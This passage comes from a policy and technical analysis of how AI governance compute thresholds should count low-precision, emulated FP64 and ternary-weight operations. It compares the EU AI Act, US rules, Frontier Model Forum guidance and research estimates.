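Erben and colleagues built on the Forum's brief in their study for the Joint Research Centre, and the Commission drew on input from the same pool of experts when it wrote its guidelines. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally across formats, because they say models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally between formats such as FP32, FP16 and FP8. The evidence for FP8 supports this reasonably well, but they offer none for FP4, where each operation contributes noticeably less.

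The text recommends counting the operations actually performed, but makes an exception for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. For BitNet, a footnote uses energy consumption to reduce the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 0.16, a much larger reduction than weighting by bit length would give for most low-precision formats.

The study is clearer on sparsity than any of the laws because it counts only operations on nonzero parameters. It also recommends combining the hardware and model estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For DeepSeek-V3, combining the mistaken hardware estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ with the model-based 3.3 × 10²⁴ gives 4.6 × 10²⁴. This reduces the precision error from a factor of 2.3 to 1.4, but the model-based estimate alone is more accurate.

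### The wording compared

"Silent" means that the text has no explicit rule, even where its wording favors one reading.

| Text | Operations that count | Precision weight | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Floating-point | Silent | Silent |
| Commission guidelines | "All operations"; silent on integers | None; equal counting stated | Silent |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Integer or floating-point | Silent | Silent |
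| 2024 reporting proposal, training runs | Computational, including integer and floating-point | Silent | Silent |
| 2024 reporting proposal, clusters | Computational, including integer and floating-point | Silent | Excluded from peak speed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, model weights (never enforced) | Mathematical | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 53 | Integer or floating-point | Silent | Silent |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Integer or floating-point | Silent | Silent |
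| Frontier Model Forum | Integer or floating-point | None; equal counting stated | Silent |
| Erben and colleagues | "All operations"; silent on integers | None, except an energy-based figure for BitNet | Only nonzero parameters count |

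## What counts as one operation when arithmetic is emulated or has no multiplications?

The rules above differ in how much each operation should count, but all of them require knowing how many operations a calculation contains. Emulation and ternary models make that number harder to determine. Emulation builds one 64-bit multiplication out of many multiplications with fewer bits. Ternary models have only −1, 0 and 1 as weights, so a chip can apply a weight by adding, subtracting or skipping a number instead of multiplying.

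### Splitting a 64-bit number

As chipmakers cut FP64 circuits to make room for shorter formats, scientists have turned to software that computes 64-bit matrix products on the low-precision units. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, named after one of its inventors, Katsuhisa Ozaki. Its first version works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to compute 1,234 × 5,678. It splits each number into two slices and multiplies every pair:

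$$(12 \times 56) \times 10{,}000 + (12 \times 78 + 34 \times 56) \times 100 + 34 \times 78 = 7{,}006{,}652$$

One four-digit multiplication has become four two-digit ones. Leaving out the least important product, 34 × 78, reduces the number to three and makes the answer 0.04% too small.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) say in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that FP64's 53-bit mantissa needs seven or eight INT8 slices. Multiplying every pair of slices takes 49 to 64 products, or 28 to 36 without the least important ones.

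The second version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders. To compute 23 × 31, divide both numbers by 9, 10 and 11. The remainders are 5, 3 and 1 for 23, and 4, 1 and 9 for 31. Multiplying the matching pairs and taking remainders again gives 2, 3 and 9. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) with those remainders is 713, which is the right answer. This took three small multiplications, while using two slices per number would have taken four.

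The divisors (moduli) must share no factors, and their product must exceed the range of possible results. For 64-bit inputs and sums of 16,384 products, that range takes 121 bits. An INT8 number can hold any remainder for a modulus up to 256. Each such modulus contributes at most 8 bits, so 15 moduli are too few and 16 are enough. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) proved in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* that no INT8 scheme of this type can use fewer.

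Floating-point formats need more products because they can't represent every whole number. FP4's values, doubled to make them whole, include 4 and 6 but not 5. The software can store 5 in two parts, −8 and 1, as −8 + 13 × 1, but multiplying numbers stored in two parts usually takes three or four products. The next table gives the smallest counts that Mazumder and colleagues found, along with the total weighted by bit length, relative to native FP64.

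| Method | Multiply-accumulates per 64-bit one | Weighted by bit length |
|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | 1 | 1 |
| INT8 | 16 | 2 |
| FP8 | 30 | 3.75 |
| FP4 | 59 | 3.7 |

Counting every operation equally therefore makes the total for the same matrix multiplication up to 59 times as large, depending on the format. Weighting operations by bit length narrows this range but doesn't remove it. Counting bit operations, which weights each operation by the product of its two input lengths, would make the INT8 version's total a quarter of the native version's.

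The count can also depend on the data. According to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, the cuBLAS library checks the inputs and sets how many bits to keep, or falls back to native FP64. Two matrix multiplications of the same size can therefore take different numbers of INT8 operations.

### Measured speed and accuracy

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Ozaki-II on three chips. The table shows their results for square matrices with 32,768 rows, in trillions of operations per second. The last column is the emulated rate multiplied by the number of products, which is 16 for INT8 and 36 for FP8. The 36 follows Mazumder and colleagues, who count three products for each of the 12 moduli in Uchino and Ozaki's (2026) FP8 method.

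| Chip and format | Native FP64 | Emulated FP64 | Speedup | Low-precision operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, INT8 | 66 | 134 | 2.0× | 2,150 |
| B200, INT8 | 36 | 127 | 3.5× | 2,030 |
| B200, FP8 | 36 | 67 | 1.8× | 2,400 |
| GB300, INT8 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 8.2× | 145 |
| GB300, FP8 | 1.1 | 74 | 67× | 2,670 |

The GB300's 67-fold speedup is mostly due to its slow native FP64. Its best absolute result here is well below the B200's. Mazumder and colleagues reached 83 times native speed on a B300 with FP4.

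Utilization figures become absurd when the operations and the peak are for different kinds of arithmetic. Dividing the GB300's 74 trillion emulated operations per second by its native FP64 peak of about 1.3 trillion gives 5,700%, while dividing the 2,670 trillion FP8 operations per second by the dense FP8 peak gives 53%.

Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate that FP8 emulation could run at most 641 times as fast as native FP64 on the GB300, but this limit seems too high. They use the sparse FP8 peak of 10,000 trillion operations per second and count one product per modulus instead of three. With the dense peak and 36 products, three for each of the 12 moduli, the limit is about 107 times.

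Emulation is slower than native FP64 for small matrices, because splitting the inputs and reassembling the results takes up most of the time. At 1,024 rows, INT8 emulation with 16 moduli ran at 0.29 times native speed on the B200. Emulation also raised total memory use from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes for the largest matrices tested.

Emulation can be much less accurate than native FP64 on some inputs, although NVIDIA describes it as "matching or even exceeding native IEEE754 accuracy". In ordinary tests, Świrydowicz and colleagues found that emulated and native results were very close. Emulated results were also bit-for-bit identical across all three chips, while native ones sometimes differed. They then multiplied each column of one matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other by the same number, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the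 same answer as before, but the emulated answer became less accurate as the powers grew more extreme, and was badly wrong once they ranged beyond about 2³⁴ in either direction.

Ozaki-II can lose accuracy because it uses one scale for each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, much as block scaling shares a scale within a block. A number far smaller than the others in its row or column therefore loses its last bits. The test used a research library, and NVIDIA's input checks are meant to catch such cases. An emulated FP64 operation is thus equivalent to a native one for many inputs, but not necessarily for all.

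### How chipmakers quote emulated rates

A specification table for Rubin, reproduced by Wccftech, gives two 64-bit rates, 33 trillion operations per second for "FP64" and 200 trillion for "FP64 DGEMM", the standard name for a 64-bit matrix multiplication. The 200 trillion figure is an emulated rate. NVIDIA's product page has since listed only the 33 trillion figure.

The 200 trillion figure is close to what software can reach. NVIDIA (2026) reported up to 175 trillion operations per second on Rubin, 5.5 times native speed, and 147 trillion on the GB200. But we can't tell from these figures how many low-precision operations the hardware ran. If each emulated operation took 16 INT8 products, 175 trillion per second would require 2,800 trillion INT8 operations per second, 11 times Rubin's listed INT8 peak. NVIDIA mentions a new Rubin format called TI16 that speeds up emulation, so the ordinary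 INT8 count evidently doesn't apply.

AMD quotes native rates instead. It first projected that its MI430X would exceed 200 trillion native FP64 operations per second, which AMD (2026) described as more than six times Rubin's performance. The projected rate was about equal to Rubin's emulated rate. AMD now advertises "up to 288 TFLOPS of hardware-based FP64 performance", which is 8.7 times Rubin's native rate and 1.4 times its emulated rate.

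The fair comparison depends on the program. Emulation speeds up only large matrix multiplications, and Świrydowicz and colleagues found that these dominated just one of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks they examined. The researchers all work for AMD, which made the same argument at a supercomputing conference in November, as Kampman (2026) reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*. But NVIDIA's own results also show that the gain is smaller in complete programs. Emulation sped up a quantum chemistry calculation by a factor of 2 on Rubin and 1.4 on the GB200.

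The older export-control score, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only 64-bit operations, so emulation could change it. It takes eight Rubins to exceed the limit of 70 weighted teraflops at the native rate, but it would take only two if officials accepted the emulated rate. Total Processing Performance wouldn't change, because Rubin's emulated rate times 64 bits is 12,800, far below its existing score of 140,000.

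### Emulation in a training total

Developers don't train large AI models in FP64, but the same question could arise with FP32. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, counting the leading 1, and a BF16 mantissa has 8, so three BF16 numbers can hold one FP32 number. Multiplying two FP32 numbers this way takes nine BF16 products, one for each pair of parts, and NVIDIA calls its version of this method BF16x9.

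Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FP32 operations and emulates all of them this way. The model formula gives 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate based on the BF16 peak and the chips' measured BF16 utilization gives 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. The first figure is the better measure of training compute, because the nine products together replace one multiplication and add no further training. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out repeated operations for the same reason. The larger figure is still the right one for calculating how heavily the chips were used.

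### Arithmetic with ternary weights

BitNet is a family of language models from Microsoft Research and its collaborators. The original version used weights of −1 and 1 (Wang, Ma and colleagues, *BitNet*, 2023). Its successor, BitNet b1.58, added 0 (*The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, 2024). A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Both versions use 8-bit activations.

Take weights of 1, 0, −1 and 1 and activations of 5, 2, 3 and 4. An ordinary chip computes

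$$1 \times 5 + 0 \times 2 + (-1) \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 6$$

with four multiplications. A chip designed for ternary weights could compute 5 − 3 + 4 and skip the 2. It would still need to multiply each finished sum by a scale factor, but that is one multiplication for thousands of weights.

Training is less simple because, as in other low-precision training, the software updates a high-precision master copy of each weight, then rounds it for each forward pass. BitNet b1.58 divides the weights by their average magnitude and rounds each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. For weights of 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7, the average magnitude is 0.475, and the rounded weights are 1, 0, 0 and −1.

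Rounding also blocks the error signal, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. BitNet therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when computing gradients. Wang and colleagues store the gradients and the optimizer state in high precision. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) accompanies the release of two sets of weights for a later 2-billion-parameter model: BF16 master weights for training only, and packed ternary weights for inference only.

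Some ternary models are made without ternary training. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) converts a model that has already been trained, so all of the original training operations still count.

### Where the 0.16 comes from

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the training formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for large BitNet models. They start from a table by Wang and colleagues that estimates the energy a 30-billion-parameter model uses for arithmetic on 7 nm chips:

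$$\frac{5.21 + 2.45}{0.06 + 0.14} = \frac{7.66}{0.20} \approx 38.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{6}{38.3} \approx 0.16$$

The first number in each sum is for multiplications and the second for additions. The top line is an ordinary FP16 model and the bottom line is BitNet. (The table is in joules. Erben and colleagues write picojoules, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

The ratio describes inference, according to the paper's footnote, and the energy figures confirm this. At 0.34 picojoules per FP16 multiplication, 5.21 joules is enough for about 15 trillion multiplications, or one for each of 30 billion parameters and 512 tokens. That is a single forward pass, which accounts for only 2 of the 6 operations in the training formula. Even if the energy ratio were a valid way to count operations, applying it to the forward pass alone would give 2/38.3 + 4, or about 4.05, instead of 6.

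Energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, though. Removing every multiplication would cut the FP16 model's energy by a factor of only 3.1. Most of the rest of the saving comes from replacing FP16 additions with 8-bit ones, which use less energy, so the 0.16 coefficient is largely an adjustment for low precision. That conflicts with the study's own rule of counting operations equally regardless of precision. Applying the study's BitNet method to other formats, using the energy figures in *BitNet*, would give coefficients of about 0.9 for INT8 and 20 for FP32.

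The result also changes with details that have nothing to do with how many operations a run contains:

| Energy comparison | Ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP16 | 38 | 0.16 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP16 | 28 | 0.21 |
| 30 billion parameters, 45 nm, against FP16 | 32 | 0.19 |
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP32 | 130 | 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues used energy as their measure because, they argued, FLOP estimates don't suit models that run mostly on integer arithmetic. They also wanted to compare the resources needed to run models after training. They didn't propose a new coefficient for training compute.

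### Counting ternary training consistently

A consistent count covers each of the three matrix multiplications in a training step. The table gives operations per parameter per token, assuming in the last two columns that the hardware takes full advantage of ternary weights.

| Step | Ordinary model | Ternary, no multiplications by weights | Ternary, a third of weights zero and skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
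| Forward pass | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Passing the error signal back | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Computing weight changes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3.3 |

Ternary weights, like sparse weights, don't reduce the number of operations in the third step, because that step doesn't use the weights. The coefficient therefore can't fall below 2, more than 12 times the suggested 0.16, even if the other two steps took no operations.

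For ternary weights, the factor in the standard formula stays at 6 on current chips. NVIDIA's list of Tensor Core formats has no ternary format, so software has to store the weights in a longer one, and the chip multiplies by 1 or 0 as it would by any other number. Erben and colleagues' rule of counting the operations performed therefore gives the standard formula.

The 2-billion-parameter BitNet model was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP with a coefficient of 6, 3.2 × 10²² with 4, and 1.3 × 10²¹ with the energy-based coefficient of 0.16. All three totals are far below any threshold for advanced models. A ternary model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, would require 3.8 × 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same three coefficients. The first two totals exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, while the energy-based total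 is a tenth of it.

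## Should low-precision operations be discounted in AI thresholds?

Once a regulator knows how many operations a training run contains, it still has to decide whether they all count the same. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) said it was unclear how measures of training compute should handle quantization, the use of numbers with fewer bits. The European Commission has since decided that, in the EU, every operation counts once.

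Discounting low-precision operations can change which duties a developer has. A provider whose model crosses the EU's 10²⁵-operation threshold has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

### Four counting rules

Any discount for low precision multiplies the operations in each number format f by a weight w, then adds up the results:

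$$\text{counted total} = \sum_f w_f \times \text{operations}_f$$

Under equal counting, every weight is 1. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all recommend this for training totals, and Epoch AI adds up pretraining and post-training operations without weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the Forum's guidelines create loopholes, for example by leaving out discarded branches, but they don't object to treating all precisions alike.

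Bit-length weighting gives an FP8 operation a weight of 0.5 and an FP4 operation 0.25, relative to BF16. US export controls score chips this way, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues made the same assumption about training compute in their 2024 scaling law. None of the legal thresholds for training compute uses this weighting.

A third rule would weight each operation by its measured contribution to the model. Evidence from training runs suggests a weight of 0.9 or more for FP8 and roughly 0.45 to 0.8 for FP4. No regulator does this. The most similar measure is "effective compute", which adjusts a training total for improvements in training methods. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, considers it most suitable for companies' internal safety policies.

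The fourth rule weights operations by the energy or money they use. Erben and colleagues used energy for their BitNet exception, and Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider the cost or energy use of training when it designates a model individually. Casper and colleagues propose adding a cost threshold to the compute threshold instead of weighting operations by cost. Crossing either threshold would trigger the duties.

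### Three thousand H100s for 90 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 90 days. In BF16, at 40% of peak, the chips perform

$$3{,}000 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \text{ s} \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.40 \approx 9.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just under the EU line. In FP8, at 35% of the FP8 peak, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵, well over it. With 100 billion active parameters, the model could train on about 15 trillion tokens in BF16 or 27 trillion in FP8.

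| Rule | Weight of an FP8 operation | BF16 run | FP8 run | FP8 run over 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Bit length | 0.5 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Measured contribution | 0.9–0.97 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5–1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Cost | 0.57 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

In the cost row, both runs take 6.48 million chip-hours, or about $11.7 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim assumed for an H100 (he called this optimistic). The FP8 run gets 1.75 times as many operations for the same money, so each operation costs 0.57 times as much as in the other run. An energy rule would give nearly the same result if the chips drew equal power in both formats. But a regulator who based the energy weight on measurements of arithmetic circuits alone could get a weight as low as a quarter.

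Bit-length weighting counts the FP8 run as smaller than the BF16 run, even though the FP8 run trains the same model on 75% more data. This happens whenever FP8 is less than twice as fast in practice, as is usually the case. The 35% in this example is generous. At the speedups of 1.3 to 1.5 times that NVIDIA measured on H100s, the FP8 run would perform 1.2 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still over the threshold, but bit-length weighting would reduce the count to between 6.0 and 7.1 × 10²⁴. Switching to FP8 would therefore lower a developer's count more if the developer used FP8 less efficiently.

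There is also more than one way to weight by bits. The US chip score ignores the length of the running sum, which is usually 32 bits. If a law weighted the multiplication and the addition each by its own inputs, the weight of an FP8 operation would be

$$\frac{8 + 32}{16 + 32} \approx 0.83$$

and an FP4 operation would have a weight of 0.75. The FP8 run would then count as 1.3 × 10²⁵ and cross the line after all. A law that adopted bit-length weighting would have to say which version it meant.

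### Does capability follow the number of operations?

The Forum's case for equal counting rests on the claim that a low-precision operation contributes as much to training as a higher-precision one. The evidence for FP8 supports this claim well. Besides DeepSeek's comparisons, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes FP8 training for the Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters. The training software recomputes some steps in higher precision to check for rounding errors.

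The claim is weaker for FP4, which is the best reason to consider a discount. The next table compares the two main rules with estimates of what each operation contributes.

| Format | Estimated value per operation | Equal counting | Bit-length weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 0.9–0.97 | 1.03–1.1× too high | 1.8–1.9× too low |
| FP4 | 0.45–0.8 | 1.25–2.2× too high | 1.8–3.2× too low |

Equal counting is much closer for FP8. It is also closer for FP4 if an operation is worth more than 0.5, and every estimate except the lowest is above that.

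Counting all operations equally may put an FP4 model over the threshold when it is somewhat less capable than its total suggests, while weighting operations by bit length may miss a model that belongs above it. The first error does less harm if the threshold only triggers a closer look, which is how Heim thinks thresholds should work. He adds that an exact count isn't critical because training compute grows by orders of magnitude.

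That reply is less convincing for a developer just above the threshold, because the EU's duties begin there. A developer might want a model as good as 9 × 10²⁴ BF16 operations would produce. Training it in BF16 would stay under the threshold, but training it in FP4 would need between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would take on extra duties for a model that is no more capable.

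The developer can avoid this by training in BF16, which adds less chip-time than the peak rates suggest. At the speeds NVIDIA measured on B200s, the BF16 run takes about 2.1 million chip-hours and the FP4 run takes 1.7 to 3.0 million. Equal counting therefore adds at most about 0.4 million chip-hours, or about a fifth of the BF16 run, and adds none if the FP4 penalty is large.

### Why not use the measured values?

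A regulator could give FP4 operations a weight in the middle of the estimates, say 0.6. In principle, this is the right rule for a threshold used as a proxy for capability. But Heim rejects using effective compute for regulation, at least for now, and several of his objections also apply to this weighting.

One problem with discounting low-precision operations is that someone has to choose the measure of performance. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter comparison, the gap in loss implies a weight of 0.45, while the nearly equal benchmark scores imply a weight close to 1. Another problem is that developers can calculate their training compute before they start, but they learn how much performance a low-precision recipe lost only by comparing it with a higher-precision run. Hardly anyone will pay for that second run at frontier scale. There is also little research, and Heim worries that publishing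 such figures would expose a company's progress to its competitors.

A fixed weight would also go out of date as recipes improve. Agrusa and colleagues noticeably reduced the FP4 loss gap by changing the recipe while keeping the format. A developer with a better recipe than the one used to set the official weight would get a discount for a quality loss its model didn't suffer.

The training method can affect an operation's value more than its precision does. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that further pretraining with the same compute would have barely changed the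 score. A rule that discounted FP4 by 40% but counted reasoning training at full value would correct a small distortion and leave a much larger one. Epoch AI doesn't propose weights for training methods, because the value of each method depends on the others.

Any weighted rule also needs more records. If all operations count equally, the numbers of parameters and tokens are enough for a good estimate. If they are weighted by format, the developer has to report how many operations ran in each format, and an inspector has to check the split. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares three FP4 training methods by how much high-precision work they add outside the FP4 multiplications, and warns that this work can become a bottleneck at scale. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemized, auditable reports anyway, so a breakdown by format is feasible,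 but it is much harder for an outsider to confirm than a token count.

### What developers could gain from a discount

A developer can switch to a lower-precision number format without changing the model's size or training data. If low-precision operations count for less, the developer could therefore train a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

If every operation in a run used FP4, bit-length weighting would allow 4 × 10²⁵ operations under the EU line. Real recipes mix formats. With 16% of operations in BF16, as in NVIDIA's recipe for linear layers, the average weight is

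$$0.16 \times 1 + 0.84 \times 0.25 = 0.37$$

so the developer could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. At 0.45 to 0.8 each, they would be worth 1.2 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ BF16 operations, up to twice what the threshold allows a developer that trains in BF16.

Finishing in high precision could make this even more attractive. If the developer switches everything to BF16 for the last 5% of operations, the average weight rises only to 0.40, which still allows 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the switch recovers most of the lost quality, as NVIDIA's test with the 12-billion-parameter model suggests it might, nearly all of those operations would contribute as much to the model's capability as BF16 operations.

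Developers already have a good reason to use low-precision formats, because they make training faster. A discount would reward developers for a choice that many would make anyway, and would give those near the threshold an added incentive. A defender of weighting could answer that nobody will risk an unstable FP4 run just to lower their reported compute, but faster training would also be a reason to take that risk.

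Discounting low-precision operations would also make small definitions matter, such as whether NVFP4 has 4 bits or 4.5, and whether TF32 has 19 or 32. If all operations count equally, none of these questions matter, except whether the EU's definition includes integer operations. A developer can still lower its count by moving from FP8 to BF16, but only because its chips then do less training in the same time.

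Casper and colleagues designed their principles with this kind of gaming in mind. They would count the compute a developer actually uses, including multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out. The same principle supports counting an FP4 operation in full, because the chip performs it and training uses the result, and excluding the multiplications that 2:4 sparse hardware skips.

### Cheaper runs and a fixed threshold

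The case for discounting low-precision operations is stronger if the threshold is meant to identify well-funded developers. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) traces the shift from FP16 in 2016 to FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2025. If all operations count equally, each step makes it cheaper to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold starts to cover smaller developers.

The choice of number format already affects published cost estimates. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost of reaching each threshold on H100s, assuming FP8 and 40% utilization. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $6.3 million at $1.80 an hour. In BF16 at the same utilization, both figures double. However, 40% is optimistic for FP8, so the true gap is smaller.

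Newer chips have lowered the price more than shorter formats have. An H100 running in BF16 at 40% utilization needs 7.0 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. A B200 needs 2.4 million in BF16, 1.8 million in FP8 and 1.5 million in FP4, at the speeds NVIDIA measured. Bit-length weighting would do nothing about the first and largest drop. (A B200 costs more per hour than an H100, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in time.)

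Weighting by bit length has one practical advantage for inspectors. An H100's peak multiplied by bit length is the same in BF16 and FP8, so an inspector can calculate a run's largest possible weighted total from the number of chips and the length of the run, without knowing the format. In the 3,000-chip example, the two weighted totals differ by only 12%. Inspectors would still need to know the format for newer chips such as Rubin, whose weighted peak is 2.2 times as high in FP8 as in BF16.

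A regulator that cares about spending could also measure it directly. Casper and colleagues point out that cost and compute can diverge, since machine-generated data takes a lot of compute but little money, while human-written data takes a lot of money but little compute. If the regulator sets a threshold for each, a developer has less to gain from shifting between them. Combining the two in a single weighted count would lose that protection.

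### Moving the threshold instead

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to keep up with technology, and gives "increased hardware efficiency" as one example. Heim calls this example "somewhat misplaced". He argues that better hardware makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper but doesn't change what a model trained with them can do. Better algorithms do change it, so he considers them the proper reason to reconsider the threshold.

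By that reasoning, FP4's loss of quality is a reason to raise the threshold, but its speedup is not. Lower quality means that a given number of operations produces less capability. If most frontier developers trained in FP4 and each FP4 operation contributed as much as 0.6 BF16 operations, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ would restore the level of capability it originally corresponded to. Developers still using BF16 could use more compute before reaching the threshold, but no developer could lower its count by changing formats.

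Regulators also have reason to move the threshold because they can examine only a limited number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues would rather use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they expect training compute to keep growing four- to five-fold a year. At that rate, halving the count for FP8 would offset only five or six months of growth, and quartering it for FP4 would offset about a year or less. Under their scheme, one six-monthly review would roughly double the threshold, which has about the same effect as halving the count for FP8.

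They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the leading developer switched to FP4 and performed 1.6 times as many operations in the same time, the threshold would also rise by a factor of 1.6. They see drawbacks that have little to do with precision. Developers couldn't plan around such a threshold, leading companies might disclose information strategically to shift it, and it might fail to account for improvements in algorithms.

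There can also be reasons to lower a threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, even the largest estimate of the FP4 penalty equals less than nine months of progress. MIRI's proposal lets negotiators adjust the thresholds, and any adjustment could include a correction for number formats.

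### Can chip controls and model thresholds use different rules?

The AI Diffusion Rule weighted operations by bit length for chips but not for training runs. These choices are compatible because the two counts had different purposes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes export controls as limiting the processing performance of chips to cut off access to powerful hardware. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), by contrast, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

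An export official has to score a chip without knowing which format the buyer will choose. Multiplying a chip's operations per second by bit length gives most chips about the same score in every format, so the official doesn't need to guess. The weighting also keeps a new format from dominating the comparison. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in BF16 and has 2.3 times its TPP. If officials compared each chip's highest operation rate without this weighting, the ratio would be 4.5, almost entirely because the B200 supports FP4.

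Once a training run is finished, the buyer has already made that choice and the chips have performed a definite number of operations. The remaining question is how much those operations improved the model, and a weight based on circuit size or bandwidth doesn't measure that.

Limits on training totals and limits on computing capacity have to fit together when one supports the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development internationally. Four set numerical thresholds, and three of those limit both quantities. One, by Miotti, would regulate computing capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Without a stated precision, that threshold could mean 25 Rubin chips at their BF16 peak or three at their dense FP4 peak.

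MIRI's proposed agreement would limit unmonitored hardware to 16 H100s, which MIRI calculates would need 730 days to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. A run that long would be unprecedented, and inspectors might detect it. The 730-day figure matches the chips' BF16 peak at 100% utilization. At their FP8 peak, they would need 365 days. If the agreement used 8-bit speed to convert its limit to newer chips, an evader could use six GB300s, which would need only about 130 days at their dense FP4 peak. Real runs would take several times longer in every format, but a capacity limit set at one precision can still weaken a training limit that counts operations at another. To keep the two limits aligned, negotiators would have to calculate the time to reach the training limit using the fastest format in which the permitted chips can train.
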